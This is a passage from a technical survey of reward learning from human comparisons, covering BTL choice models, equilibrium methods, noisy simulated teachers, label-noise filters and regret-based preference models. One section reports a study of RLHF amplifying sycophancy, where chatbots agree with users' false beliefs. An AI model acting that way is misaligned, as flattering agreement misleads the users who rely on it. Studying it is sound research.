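where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are replies from the two policies and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. If the payoff were the log-odds instead of the probability, and choices followed BTL, the game would split into two separate problems of maximising a reward. Each would be the ordinary method. With probabilities as payoffs, the two methods can give different policies even when BTL is correct, unless the penalty is negligible.

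Computing the equilibrium is harder than maximising a reward because the objective changes with the opponent. Later work focuses partly on this difficulty. Raheja and Pochhi mention EGPO, a method whose final policy converges to the equilibrium, so the developer need not average over all the policies from training.

### The case for a single score

Giving each reply a single score makes it simple to rank any number of replies, and requires estimating far fewer numbers than a general preference model does.

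Learning an equilibrium from data collected in advance also requires the data to cover a wide range of replies. The error bound of Ye and colleagues shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of answers, but it also contains a *coverage coefficient*, which measures how well the data cover the equilibrium policy's replies paired with those of any possible rival policy. Ye and colleagues expect this coefficient to become extremely large for language models, because policies quickly start writing replies that other policies would almost never produce. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, which means that the models' probabilities for the same long reply typically differ by a factor of around $e^{456}$. Their online version collects new comparisons during training instead. Reward models also fail on unfamiliar replies, though to a lesser degree.

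In one direct comparison, the general model did not need more data. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons and tested which reply each chose. With Llama 3 8B as the base, the general model was right on 95% of reasoning pairs and the BTL model on 88%. With Gemma 2B, the figures were 81% and 74%, and the other categories hardly differed. The test counts one reply in each pair as correct, so the gain probably comes from reading both replies together rather than from the general model's ability to represent cycles.

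Ye and colleagues also cite the roughly 70% accuracy of BTL reward models in practice as a sign that human preferences are too complicated for BTL. This is weak evidence, because even if people followed BTL exactly, the true reward would predict only 70% of answers if every pair had a reward gap of 0.85.

The best argument for a single score is that some cycles are measurement errors. Suppose replies A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. People pick A over B and B over C with log-odds of 1, but C is so fluent that they pick it over A with log-odds of 0.5, so the majorities form a cycle. The average win rates are 55% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C, so the BTL fit ranks the replies correctly. But the equilibrium gives C, the worst reply, 40% of the time.

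In this example, averaging over opponents reduces the effect of one misleading comparison, but in Xing's example it lets one easy comparison outweigh a correct majority. Choosing between the methods therefore requires a judgement about what causes the cycles, which can't be made from the choice data alone.

### When log-odds and the fitted reward point in opposite directions

Misspecification can also lead to wrong predictions about what a BTL reward will favour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. They measure labellers' bias as the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one, across all such pairs, with each reply weighted by how often the starting model writes it. If choices follow BTL, this average equals the mean fitted reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting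 replies, so a positive value means that the reward favours agreement.

They then construct a counterexample with two replies of each kind, whose choice probabilities no BTL scores can reproduce:

| Comparison | Weight | Agreeing reply chosen | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree 1 and Correct 1 | 12.5% | 41% | −0.35 |
| Agree 1 and Correct 2 | 4.2% | 13% | −1.94 |
| Agree 2 and Correct 1 | 62.5% | 36% | −0.59 |
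| Agree 2 and Correct 2 | 20.8% | 98% | 3.89 |

The average log-odds are +0.316, which suggests a bias towards agreement. But the BTL fit gives agreeing replies a lower mean reward than correcting replies, by 0.066.

The contradiction comes from the last row, where a 98% win rate has log-odds large enough to outweigh the three negative values. A BTL fit, however, must reproduce each reply's total number of wins. When we add up the wins of both agreeing replies, their comparisons with each other cancel out, so the fit must also reproduce the share of mixed comparisons that agreeing replies win, which is 48%. Because the fitted gaps are small, the logistic curve is nearly straight over them, and a share below one half means a negative average gap.

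Shapira and colleagues prove that average log-odds above $\varepsilon / (\delta(1-\delta))$ guarantee a positive reward gap, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all real and fitted probabilities on those pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the counterexample, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.17 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the average would have to exceed 8.8. The condition is hard to meet whenever some comparisons are very one-sided.

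Even if BTL is exactly right, the kind of reply that wins more often can have the lower mean reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies score 1 point above the correcting replies and the other 10% score 10 points below them. Agreeing replies then win 66% of their comparisons with correcting replies, but their mean reward is 0.1 points lower. To find out which kind has the higher mean reward, a developer has to fit the reward and compare the two means.

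## Simulation experiments that change the simulated human

The counterexamples in the last two sections are deliberately extreme, so they don't show how much return an agent loses in an ordinary task. To measure this, an experimenter can swap one simulated teacher for another, keep the task and the learner the same, and compare the trained agents. But two teachers usually differ both in how many questions they get wrong and in which ones, so either difference could explain a lower return.

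### Six teachers on four robot tasks

Lee and colleagues trained agents with each of the six B-Pref teachers on four tasks. In two tasks, a two-legged robot (Walker) or a four-legged one (Quadruped) learns to walk. In the other two, a robot arm learns to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole.

The experiments tested two learners, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO repeats the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE makes better use of old recordings by recalculating the reward of everything the agent has done so far each time it refits the reward. In both, the agent first practises reaching as many different states as possible, so that the first clips show varied behaviour. Both select pairs on which three reward models' predictions differ, and fit a plain BTL reward whichever teacher answers. PEBBLE received up to 2,000 answers per run on the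 walking tasks and up to 20,000 on the arm tasks.

Each combination ran ten times, and the score is the mean of the middle half of the runs. This makes the score stable but hides rare failures. If a teacher caused two runs in ten to collapse, the score would barely change.

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, with the largest gaps on the arm tasks. Both learners did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, the three teachers that never label the worse clip as better. With Mistake and Stoc, both learners "often suffer from poor performance". Lee and colleagues plot these scores but don't list them, and they describe the drops only in words.

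These results don't show which kind of error does more damage. Mistake reverses 10% of its answers on every task, but Stoc's error rate, which the paper doesn't report, depends on the scale of the rewards. Because rewards are larger on the arm tasks, Stoc may have made more errors than Mistake on the walking tasks and fewer on the arm tasks. To match the two teachers, an experimenter would have to tune $\beta$ for each task until Stoc also got 10% of the questions wrong, and keep adjusting it during training as the questions changed.

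On Quadruped, the harder walking task, Skip and Equal gave better results than the error-free Oracle. One likely reason is that a tie indicates to a BTL learner that two returns are close. If two clips have returns of 30 and 30.1, Oracle prefers the second, and the learner's loss keeps falling as the two fitted returns move apart. Equal declares a tie, and the loss is lowest when the fitted returns are equal, which is nearly right. Skip has a similar but weaker effect. Rewards in these tasks are never negative, so two clips that both score below the threshold must have similar returns, and dropping them removes some of Oracle's overconfident answers.

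Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, a standard remedy for wrong labels that replaces each label of $(1,0)$ with $(0.95, 0.05)$. It hardly helped PEBBLE with the Mistake teacher on Walker. This result does not count against learning models with a lapse rate, because smoothing works differently. When a label contradicts a fitted gap of 10 points, a 10% lapse rate cuts its loss from 10 to 3.0, as in the earlier example, but smoothing cuts it only to 9.5, so a single careless answer keeps almost all its influence.

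### The same error rate with different wrong labels

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, hold the error rate fixed and change which labels are wrong. Their teacher starts from error-free answers and reverses 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them. In the baseline, it picks the reversed answers at random. In the other conditions, the errors depend on the clips:

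- *Similar clips.* The teacher gets pairs wrong when the two recordings of states and actions are close together.
- *Different effort.* It gets pairs wrong when the forces in the robot's joints differ strongly in size between the clips. For the arm, the measure is how far the hand moves.
- *Unsure learner.* It gets pairs wrong when the learner's current reward model predicts almost equal returns.
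- *Similar and unsure.* This condition gives equal weight to similarity and the learner's uncertainty.

The main learner is RIME, which Cheng and colleagues built in 2024 to cope with random flips. The next table shows RIME's final return at an error rate of 30%, averaged over five runs. Cheetah is a robot running task, and Hammer and Sweep Into are robot-arm tasks.

| Which labels are wrong | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer | Sweep Into |
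|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 473 | 363 | 313 | 2,782 | 2,391 | 1,718 |
| Similar clips | 381 | 517 | 214 | 1,306 | 851 | 197 |
| Different effort | 440 | 625 | 216 | 3,477 | 1,477 | 3,897 |
| Unsure learner | 182 | 498 | 195 | 865 | 860 | 1,618 |
| Similar and unsure | 295 | 369 | 156 | 1,124 | 821 | 385 |

On Cheetah, moving the same number of errors from random pairs to pairs the learner is unsure about lowers the return by 291 points. Raising the rate of random errors from 10% to 40% lowers it by 343 points, from 652 to 309. Which labels are wrong can therefore matter almost as much as how many are wrong. The difference is most striking on Button Press at a 40% error rate, where the return is 2,907 when the errors depend on effort, 1,238 when they are random and 68 when they fall on pairs the learner is unsure about.

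Whether the four error patterns hurt more than random errors depends on the task. All four hurt more on Cheetah, Quadruped and Hammer, but less on Walker. Li and colleagues also designed an adversarial teacher that confirms the reward model's current mistakes. It was usually very harmful, but on Walker it gave a higher return than random flips at every error rate.

Five runs are too few to establish the smaller differences. On Cheetah, the drop from 473 to 182 is more than four times its standard error. On Quadruped, the drop from 313 to 195 is slightly larger than its standard error, and on Sweep Into the baseline's standard deviation is larger than its mean. Li and colleagues emphasise that at a 10% error rate, targeted errors gave lower returns than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons on the three locomotion tasks. At a 20% error rate, they did so in 11 of 24. The eight comparisons on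 each task also share one baseline of five runs, so a baseline that was high by chance could make targeted errors look worse in all eight.

These teachers also differ from a person who finds a question hard. A person who can't tell two clips apart guesses and is right half the time, while the teacher in the unsure-learner condition is always wrong on the pairs it targets. A person would have to guess on 60% of the questions to reach a 30% error rate, and the guesses would roughly cancel out. Reversed answers all push the learned reward the wrong way. None of the noise curves discussed so far can produce such consistent reversals, because under those curves people pick the better option at least half the time.

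The targeted questions are also valuable. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues found that a learner did best when it queried the pairs with the most uncertain predicted preferences.

### When a filter for wrong labels backfires

RIME compares each label with the current reward model's prediction. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the prediction and reverses some that strongly contradict it. This works well for random flips. If the model predicts a gap of 3 points, a correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one a loss of 3.05, so wrong labels are easy to detect. If the predicted gap is 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74, and the filter can't separate them. It therefore misses errors on pairs the learner is unsure about, and once those errors have distorted the reward model, RIME may start reversing correct labels.

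Li and colleagues tested three other learners on the locomotion tasks, none of which tries to detect wrong labels: PEBBLE; RUNE, which adds a bonus for exploring where the reward models disagree; and SURF, which uses its learned reward to label extra pairs. This table gives the returns on Cheetah when 40% of the labels are wrong.

| Which labels are wrong | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
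| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Unsure learner | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Similar and unsure | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME did best with the errors it was designed for and learned nothing with the other two kinds. Those two kinds affected PEBBLE and RUNE far less. PEBBLE had a lower return with errors on pairs the learner was unsure about than with random errors in only 6 of 12 cases, which covered all three locomotion tasks at all four error rates. Part of the harm therefore seems specific to RIME's filter.

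RIME did better overall than Li and colleagues suggest. Their text says that it was not the best of the four learners in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. In their tables, which cover 32 combinations of error type and rate per task, the figures are 81%, 50% and 28%. Being best of four is also a demanding standard, and compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher mean return in 13 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 21 on Walker and 28 on Quadruped. On this evidence, a developer choosing between the two would still pick RIME, unless the robot resembled Cheetah or the developer had reason to expect errors on the questions that are hardest for the learner.

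In the unsure-learner condition, the teacher's errors depend on the learner's reward model, so RIME and PEBBLE received errors on different pairs even when the condition and the error rate were the same. The random and similar-clips conditions give a cleaner comparison because their error rules don't use the learner's reward model.

Another mixture, which combines effort with uncertainty, looks especially harmful because it lowered PEBBLE's return relative to random errors in 11 of 12 cases. However, some of the harm probably comes from how Li and colleagues set the balance between effort and uncertainty. They tried several values and chose one separately for each task and error rate, calling the chosen values the optimum.

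### Errors made by vision-language models

Li and colleagues also replaced the programmed teacher with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, a language model that accepts images. The models compared pairs of still images from two tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a ball into a goal with a robot arm. For each model, they trained a second agent on labels with random errors at the same rate as that model's labels.

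| Task | Model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 7 billion | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| Pole | 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| Pole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 30% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, a labeller barely better than chance still taught the agent a good deal. Li and colleagues explain that most of its errors were on images in which the pole leaned at similar angles. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If every label has a 45.8% chance of being wrong, each carries about 0.005 bits of information. A labeller that guesses on 91.6% of the pairs and is always right on the rest has the same error rate, but its labels carry 0.084 bits on average, about 16 times as much.

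The other rows don't show the same advantage. Random errors gave the better return in four of the six comparisons, and the two larger models ran only once each. No agent solved the soccer task with either kind of label, so its rows are weak evidence about the effect of the type of error.

Li and colleagues conclude from these runs that the language model's errors depend on the images, much as in their similar-clips condition, and that human errors do too. They give examples of mistaken pairs but don't report error rates for similar and dissimilar images. They collected no answers from people and leave human studies to future work. A simulation can rank teachers by how much they harm a given learner, but it can't show which of those teachers people resemble.

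### Reward models that only need the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank chatbot replies in the right order to pick the best of several. They assume only that labellers are more accurate when the gap in value between replies is larger, which is true of BTL, probit and many other choice models.

Their formal guarantee is weaker than the argument. If a learned ordering agrees with a share $1 - \delta\varepsilon$ of the labels, with $\varepsilon$ below 0.15, then it orders at least a share $1 - 4\varepsilon - \kappa - \delta$ of the pairs correctly, where $\kappa$ is the share of pairs on which labellers fall short of a required accuracy. But no ordering can agree with noisy labels more often than the true one does. If 5% of labels are wrong, agreement can't exceed 95%, and even the most favourable $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ then guarantee a correct order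 for only 11% of pairs, whereas guessing would get 50% right. The earlier result about average win rates supports the claim better, provided that the replies to a prompt all face the same mix of opponents.

Sun and colleagues propose a simpler learner that doesn't use a choice model. It splits every comparison into two examples, a reply that won and a reply that lost, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict from a single reply whether it won. In effect, the classifier estimates each reply's average win rate, and the log-odds of that rate become the reply's score. For three replies worth 2, 1 and 0, compared equally often by people who follow BTL with $\beta = 1$, the average win rates are 81%, 50% and 19%. The scores are then 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which are in the right order, but neighbouring replies are 1.42 apart instead of 1.

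The experiment compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. Six language models (three base models and a fine-tuned version of each) wrote replies to prompts from two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. A gold reward model scored the replies, and a BTL formula turned the scores into labels. The learners were a small neural network trained with a BTL loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. Each learner then picked the best of 500 new replies to each test prompt. The outcome, measured across five repetitions, was the improvement in gold score.

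With 40,000 labels, Sun and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. The BTL learner did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors became more common, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook the BTL learner. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

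The labels always came from a BTL curve, so this result isn't evidence against the BTL model. Changing $\beta$ changes the number of errors but not the shape of the noise, which means the BTL loss was the correct one throughout, and it still lost. The classifiers' advantage must come from something else, perhaps from how strongly each learner reacts to individual wrong labels. Sun and colleagues used one default configuration for every setting, so a BTL network tuned for noisy labels might close the gap. In Kallus's experiments, one of his new methods was also ahead of DPO even when the logistic curve was right, so beating BTL on noisy simulated labels doesn't show that BTL describes the noise badly.

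The test also matches the argument closely, because picking the best of 500 replies uses only the order of the scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether getting the gaps between scores wrong does any harm. Such harm could appear if the developer trained the chatbot on the scores with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing replies to *different* prompts gave better reward models than comparing replies to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when replies to the same prompt were close in quality. They prove that, under certain conditions, mixing prompts increases the share of correct labels, because the gaps in quality become larger on average and labellers are more accurate at larger gaps. This finding depends directly on the simulated teacher, since a labeller with a constant error rate would gain no accuracy this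 way. People might even become less accurate, because it is odd to compare a good poem with a good answer about tax, and the formula doesn't account for the difficulty of such comparisons.

### Wrong assumptions about people who demonstrate

None of these experiments separates the harm done by the teacher's errors from the harm done by the learner's false assumption about them. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) does, though its learner infers the reward from a simulated person's demonstrations rather than from comparisons.

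These experiments start from a simulated person who plans perfectly and alter one part of the planning at a time. For example, the altered person may look only a few steps ahead, overestimate the chance of good outcomes, or weigh losses more heavily than gains. The learner makes its inference twice, once with the correct model of the person and once with the default model, which applies Luce's formula to the long-term value of each action. Any change from the perfect planner's result under the correct model comes from the irrationality itself, and the further loss under the default model comes from the wrong assumption about the person.

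The main test used 20 small random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The score is the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward. A learner that sees no data and considers all 64 rewards equally likely has a log loss of $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$.

The irrationality itself did little harm to reward inference and often improved it. With demonstrations of 30 steps, every type except loss aversion had at least one setting from which the learner inferred the reward better than from a perfect planner. Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each type after seeing the results, so the size of this advantage is probably exaggerated. A driving task shows how the advantage can arise. A car has to merge between two others, and four possible rewards differ in how much the driver values speed. A driver who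 plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way under all four, so the log loss is 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 of a learner without data. A driver who plans three steps ahead overtakes off the road when speed matters enough, and the log loss falls to 0.690. An error-free teacher can hide information in the same way, by giving the same answer whether the gap between two options is small or large.

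Chan and colleagues report that the harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between the types of irrationality, and that in some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the data. In a grid world, for instance, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The default model assumes that the person knows about both rewards, so the learner infers that the distant one can't be much larger.

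Log loss makes such failures look especially severe because it heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A learner that gives the true reward a probability of 99% in nine cases out of ten, and $10^{-20}$ in the tenth, has an average log loss of 4.6, which is worse than that of a learner without data. The finding that inference can be worse than using no data therefore mainly shows the danger of overconfidence.

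When the learner assumed the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength, it still did much better in many cases than with the default model. The same was true when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning only a limited number of steps ahead and discounting future rewards steeply. This fits the gradual relationship that Hong and colleagues found between errors in the human model and errors in the reward.

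These harmful effects may not carry over to comparisons, because the simulated people make planning errors and someone who judges two finished clips has no plan to make. The default model fails in these experiments because it treats a systematic bias as random noise, so the closest parallel in B-Pref is Myopic, the teacher with a short memory, rather than Mistake or Stoc.

Even in the driving task, a poor estimate of the reward did not always lead to poor driving. Chan and colleagues also ran a method that returns a single best estimate of the reward, starting its search from the true reward to avoid getting stuck. For the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the estimate had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the true reward, where 1 means the weights are in the right proportions. A car that optimised this estimate still achieved 86% of the possible improvement over driving straight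 ahead at a constant speed.

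## Studies of what people compare when they watch two clips of behaviour

The BTL model turns two scores into a choice probability, but it doesn't specify how to score a clip. Most of the simulated teachers described so far add up the rewards within the clip. By that measure, a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall includes no penalty for the crash if it ends before the car hits the wall. A clip of a car escaping a crash with a scrape scores lower because it includes the penalty for the scrape. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use this pair of clips to argue that people compare something other than total reward.

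### Three scores for the same clip

Suppose a clip $\sigma$ starts in state $s_0$, contains $n$ actions and ends in state $s_n$. As before, $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the expected returns of a state and of an action taken in it, with optimal behaviour afterwards. Without discounting, the three candidate scores are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{partial return:}\quad & G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t \\
\text{regret:}\quad & \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] \\
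\text{change in expected return:}\quad & \Delta(\sigma) = G(\sigma) + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).
\end{aligned}
$$

Regret measures how much expected return the agent lost by choosing worse actions than the optimal ones, so people who judge clips by regret prefer the clip with less of it. The change in expected return measures how much better or worse off the agent is at the end of the clip than at the start, including the reward it collected along the way. If the environment is deterministic, $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$, so the values of the intermediate states cancel and the change in expected return equals the negative of the regret. If the environment is random, the two also differ by how much better or worse the outcomes of the agent's actions were than expected.

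Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels with random exits to their driving game, and a simplified tunnel separates all three scores. A van is 10 moves from the goal by road, so $V^* = 50 - 10 = 40$. It can also enter a one-way tunnel, which takes one move and is equally likely to lead to a point 2 or 30 moves from the goal. The tunnel is worth $-1 + 0.5 \times 48 + 0.5 \times 20 = 33$ points on average, 7 fewer than the road, so entering it is a mistake. In one clip, the van drives one move along the road, and in the other it enters the tunnel and comes out 2 moves from the goal.

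| Score | Road | Lucky tunnel | Clip that people should prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | Neither |
| Regret | 0 | 7 | Road |
| Change in expected return | $-1 + 41 - 40 = 0$ | $-1 + 48 - 40 = 7$ | Tunnel |

With $\beta = 1$, a simulated teacher would choose the road 50% of the time if it compared partial returns, 99.9% of the time if it compared regret, and 0.1% of the time if it compared changes in expected return. Adjusting the noise curve could not make these probabilities agree.

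Partial return and regret can also rank two clips differently when nothing is random. If every move has a reward of −1, a clip of two moves towards the goal and a clip of two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because each wrong move loses a point and undoing it loses another.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

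Before collecting any human data, Knox and colleagues asked which score people *should* use if the aim is to learn from their answers. They call a choice model *identifiable* if, given unlimited answers to every pair of clips of a given length, any reward and discount factor that fit the answers lead to the same optimal policies as the true ones.

Regret is provably identifiable under any noise curve, and also without noise, as long as people choose the clip with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when regrets are equal. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, and no clip can have less. The clips people rank highest therefore show which actions are optimal in which states. A fitted reward that reproduces the ranking has the same clips at the top, so it has the same optimal policies.

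Partial return lacks this guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give three situations in which it fails.

When people compare partial returns without error, their answers reveal only the order of those returns. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. People would rank winning first, safety second and losing third. They would give the same ranking if a win were worth 9 points, although the gamble would then be worse than the safe action. Knox and colleagues show that this problem can also arise without gambles, even though partial returns are sums of rewards. Suppose quitting a task at once loses 10 points, while a detour to a proper exit takes two moves that lose 4 points each. The detour is better because it loses only 8 points. If each move lost 6 points, the detour would lose 12 and quitting would be better. Clips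 of one move can't distinguish the two cases, because a single move loses fewer points than quitting in both. Longer clips don't remove the problem in general, since there can always be a task whose detour is one move longer than the clip.

**Runs of different lengths.** In the driving game described earlier, the constant that people's choices don't reveal determines whether an agent should finish or drive around forever. Noise in the choices doesn't help identify it. One remedy is to treat a finished run as continuing with steps that earn zero. Adding 2 points to every real move then raises the return of a three-move clip by 6, but raises the return of a clip whose run ends after one move by only 2. The constant no longer cancels, so comparisons between such clips reveal it.

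If an agent can take 10 points now or 15 points one step later, it should wait if the discount factor is 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 13.5 points, but not if the factor is 0.5, which makes it worth 7.5. The immediate reward of a single step doesn't depend on the discount factor, so a developer can't infer the factor from answers about single-step clips. This matters only if the developer doesn't already know the right factor.

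The theorem guarantees that preferences based on regret identify the optimal policies in one environment, but not that they identify the whole reward function. In the gamble above, the winning and losing clips contain the same decision, so they have the same regret, and people who follow regret are indifferent between them. A reward function that gave −10 points for winning and 11 for losing would fit their answers equally well. If the chance of winning later fell to 40%, the gamble would be worth −1.6 points under the true reward but 2.6 under the reversed one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make a similar point with a lottery. Answers based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, answers based on regret show that buying a ticket was a mistake, and a learner with both kinds of answer would know more than a learner with only one.

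### How people judged delivery clips

Knox and colleagues then tested the scores on people, using a fuller version of the driving game on a ten-by-ten grid. It kept the usual road penalty, coins and 50-point destination, and added brick roads with a penalty of 2 points a move, roadblocks with a penalty of 1 more point, and sheep. Hitting a sheep lost the player 50 points and ended the run. Participants learned these values as amounts of money and practised on small maps. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

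The study recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Knox and colleagues removed 58 for poor scores on a test about the game and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 pairs. In many pairs, partial return and regret favour different clips, which helps to tell the two scores apart but makes the results unrepresentative of clips in general.

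The next table shows how well each score predicted answers held back from the fitting. Knox and colleagues fitted one scaling factor for each of the first two scores. The score in the last row has separate fitted weights for the clip's partial return and for the values of its first and last states.

| Score | Mean loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 | 50% |
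| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Freely weighted | 0.548 | 58% |

The right-hand column converts each loss $\ell$ into $e^{-\ell}$. Regret predicts better than partial return, but neither predicts well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because each "same" answer adds at least 0.693 under any model.

The fitted weights are more informative than the losses. Relative to a weight of 1 for partial return, the value of the last state received 0.94 and the value of the first state −0.53. The partial return model predicts weights of 0 for both, and the regret model predicts 1 and −1. People apparently cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the reward it collected on the way, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was. A separate check of pairs with the same difference in partial return supports this, since people still tended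 to choose the clip whose position improved more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to the loss of any model. This is weak evidence against lapses in general, because Knox and colleagues had already removed the people most likely to answer carelessly.

### Policies learned from human and synthetic answers

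Learning a reward from regret is harder than learning it from partial return, because the optimal values change whenever the learner adjusts its candidate reward. Solving the task again each time would be slow, so Knox and colleagues prepared a library of policies in advance and recorded how many coins, brick cells, sheep and so on each policy would meet from every state. To value a state under a new candidate reward, the learner multiplies these counts by the candidate's weights, adds up the results for each policy, and takes approximately the highest total in the library. For the delivery task, they built the library from 70 random rewards and excluded any policy that was optimal under the true reward.

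With about 18 to 90 human answers, the learner based on regret reached near-optimal performance more often than the one based on partial return. Knox and colleagues define near-optimal as at least 90% of the possible improvement over random moves. With 181 or more answers, both learners always reached it, so in this task enough data made up for using partial return, the wrong score.

However, that result depends on which pairs people judged. Knox and colleagues first collected only pairs in which both clips contained the same number of moves before any ending. From these answers, the partial-return learner always did worse than random moves, while the regret learner was always near-optimal. They then collected a second batch solely to help the partial-return learner, pairing clips that ended at different times or a finished run with an unfinished one. This helped because the learner could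 infer the penalty for each move from these pairs. Much of the original gap therefore came from the undetermined constant, which would have made the partial-return learner fail even if people had summed rewards perfectly.

The experiments with synthetic answers do not depend on how people behave. In 100 random versions of the delivery game, each choice model learned from labels it had generated. The table shows the number of games in which each model reached near-optimal performance.

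| Labels | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

Regret did better at every size tested, with and without noise in the labels. This is partly expected because a program needs the optimal values to compute regret, so its labels contain some of the solution to the task. Labels based on summed rewards contain information only about what happened in the clip.

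### When a learner mistakes advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why so many systems trained under the partial-return assumption work, even if people compare regret. A learner that assumes partial return fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips predict people's answers. If the answers follow regret, these numbers are the optimal advantages of the actions (the negative of each action's regret), which the learner then treats as rewards.

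Using exact advantages as the reward does not harm the policy. Optimal actions have an advantage of 0 and all others have a negative one, so an agent gets the highest possible return, 0, only by always acting optimally. Learning also becomes easier, because the agent is penalised as soon as it takes a wrong turn rather than when it arrives late. In simulations with 100,000 error-free regret labels, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

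The undetermined constant can change what an agent does. Suppose every move has a reward of −1, so a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away from it has −2. A fit to clips of equal length may raise both by 1.5 without changing any predicted answer. Driving one cell forward and one cell back then earns $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ point, so an agent that maximises its return will go back and forth forever. An agent that takes the highest-rated action in each state will still drive to the goal. A negative constant gives every loop a negative total, which is harmless here but would ruin a task in which the agent should keep going.

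Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned numbers in 1,080 runs on small grids. The returns differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best available loop's total predicted which method would do better. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of each episode moved the highest value in each state closer to 0 and reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

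A learned advantage is not a reward. If a road closes, the reward values of coins and moves remain correct, but advantages learned on the old map may send the van towards the closed road. An experiment that compares the learned values with the true reward may therefore report a failure even though the policy is optimal. If the experiment tests only the policy on the original map, it may miss that the learner has recovered an advantage instead of the reward.

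### Why the scores coincide for single chatbot replies

When a person compares two replies to the same prompt and the conversation ends there, all three scores predict the same choices. Each clip is a single action that follows the same prompt $x$. The partial return of reply $y$ is its reward $r(x,y)$, its change in expected return is $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$, and its regret is $V^*(x) - r(x,y)$. $V^*(x)$ cancels, so the choice depends only on $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$.

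Reward and regret can also rank replies differently when people compare replies to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues' simulated teacher did. A perfect answer to a trivial question has zero regret, but it may have a lower reward than a mediocre answer to an important one.

Partial return and regret also differ in a conversation with several turns. A clarifying question helps the user little by itself but may lead to a much better answer later. Developers commonly fit a score to single replies and then train the chatbot to maximise that score one reply at a time, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues point out that this choice is hard to justify under partial return, because it ignores all later turns. If labellers judge replies by regret, the same procedure makes sense, because the fitted score is an advantage and already includes the later consequences. However,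 labellers who see one reply may not be able to foresee how the conversation would continue.

### Moving people towards a chosen score

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change which score people use to compare clips while keeping the reward fixed. In one experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or its regret. In another, participants learned to calculate a score, practised on twelve pairs with feedback, and then judged clips from the delivery game. In a variant, participants learned the score in the delivery game but judged clips from a new game, where a spaceship flies past asteroids to Earth and the rewards differ. The mildest change was to the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

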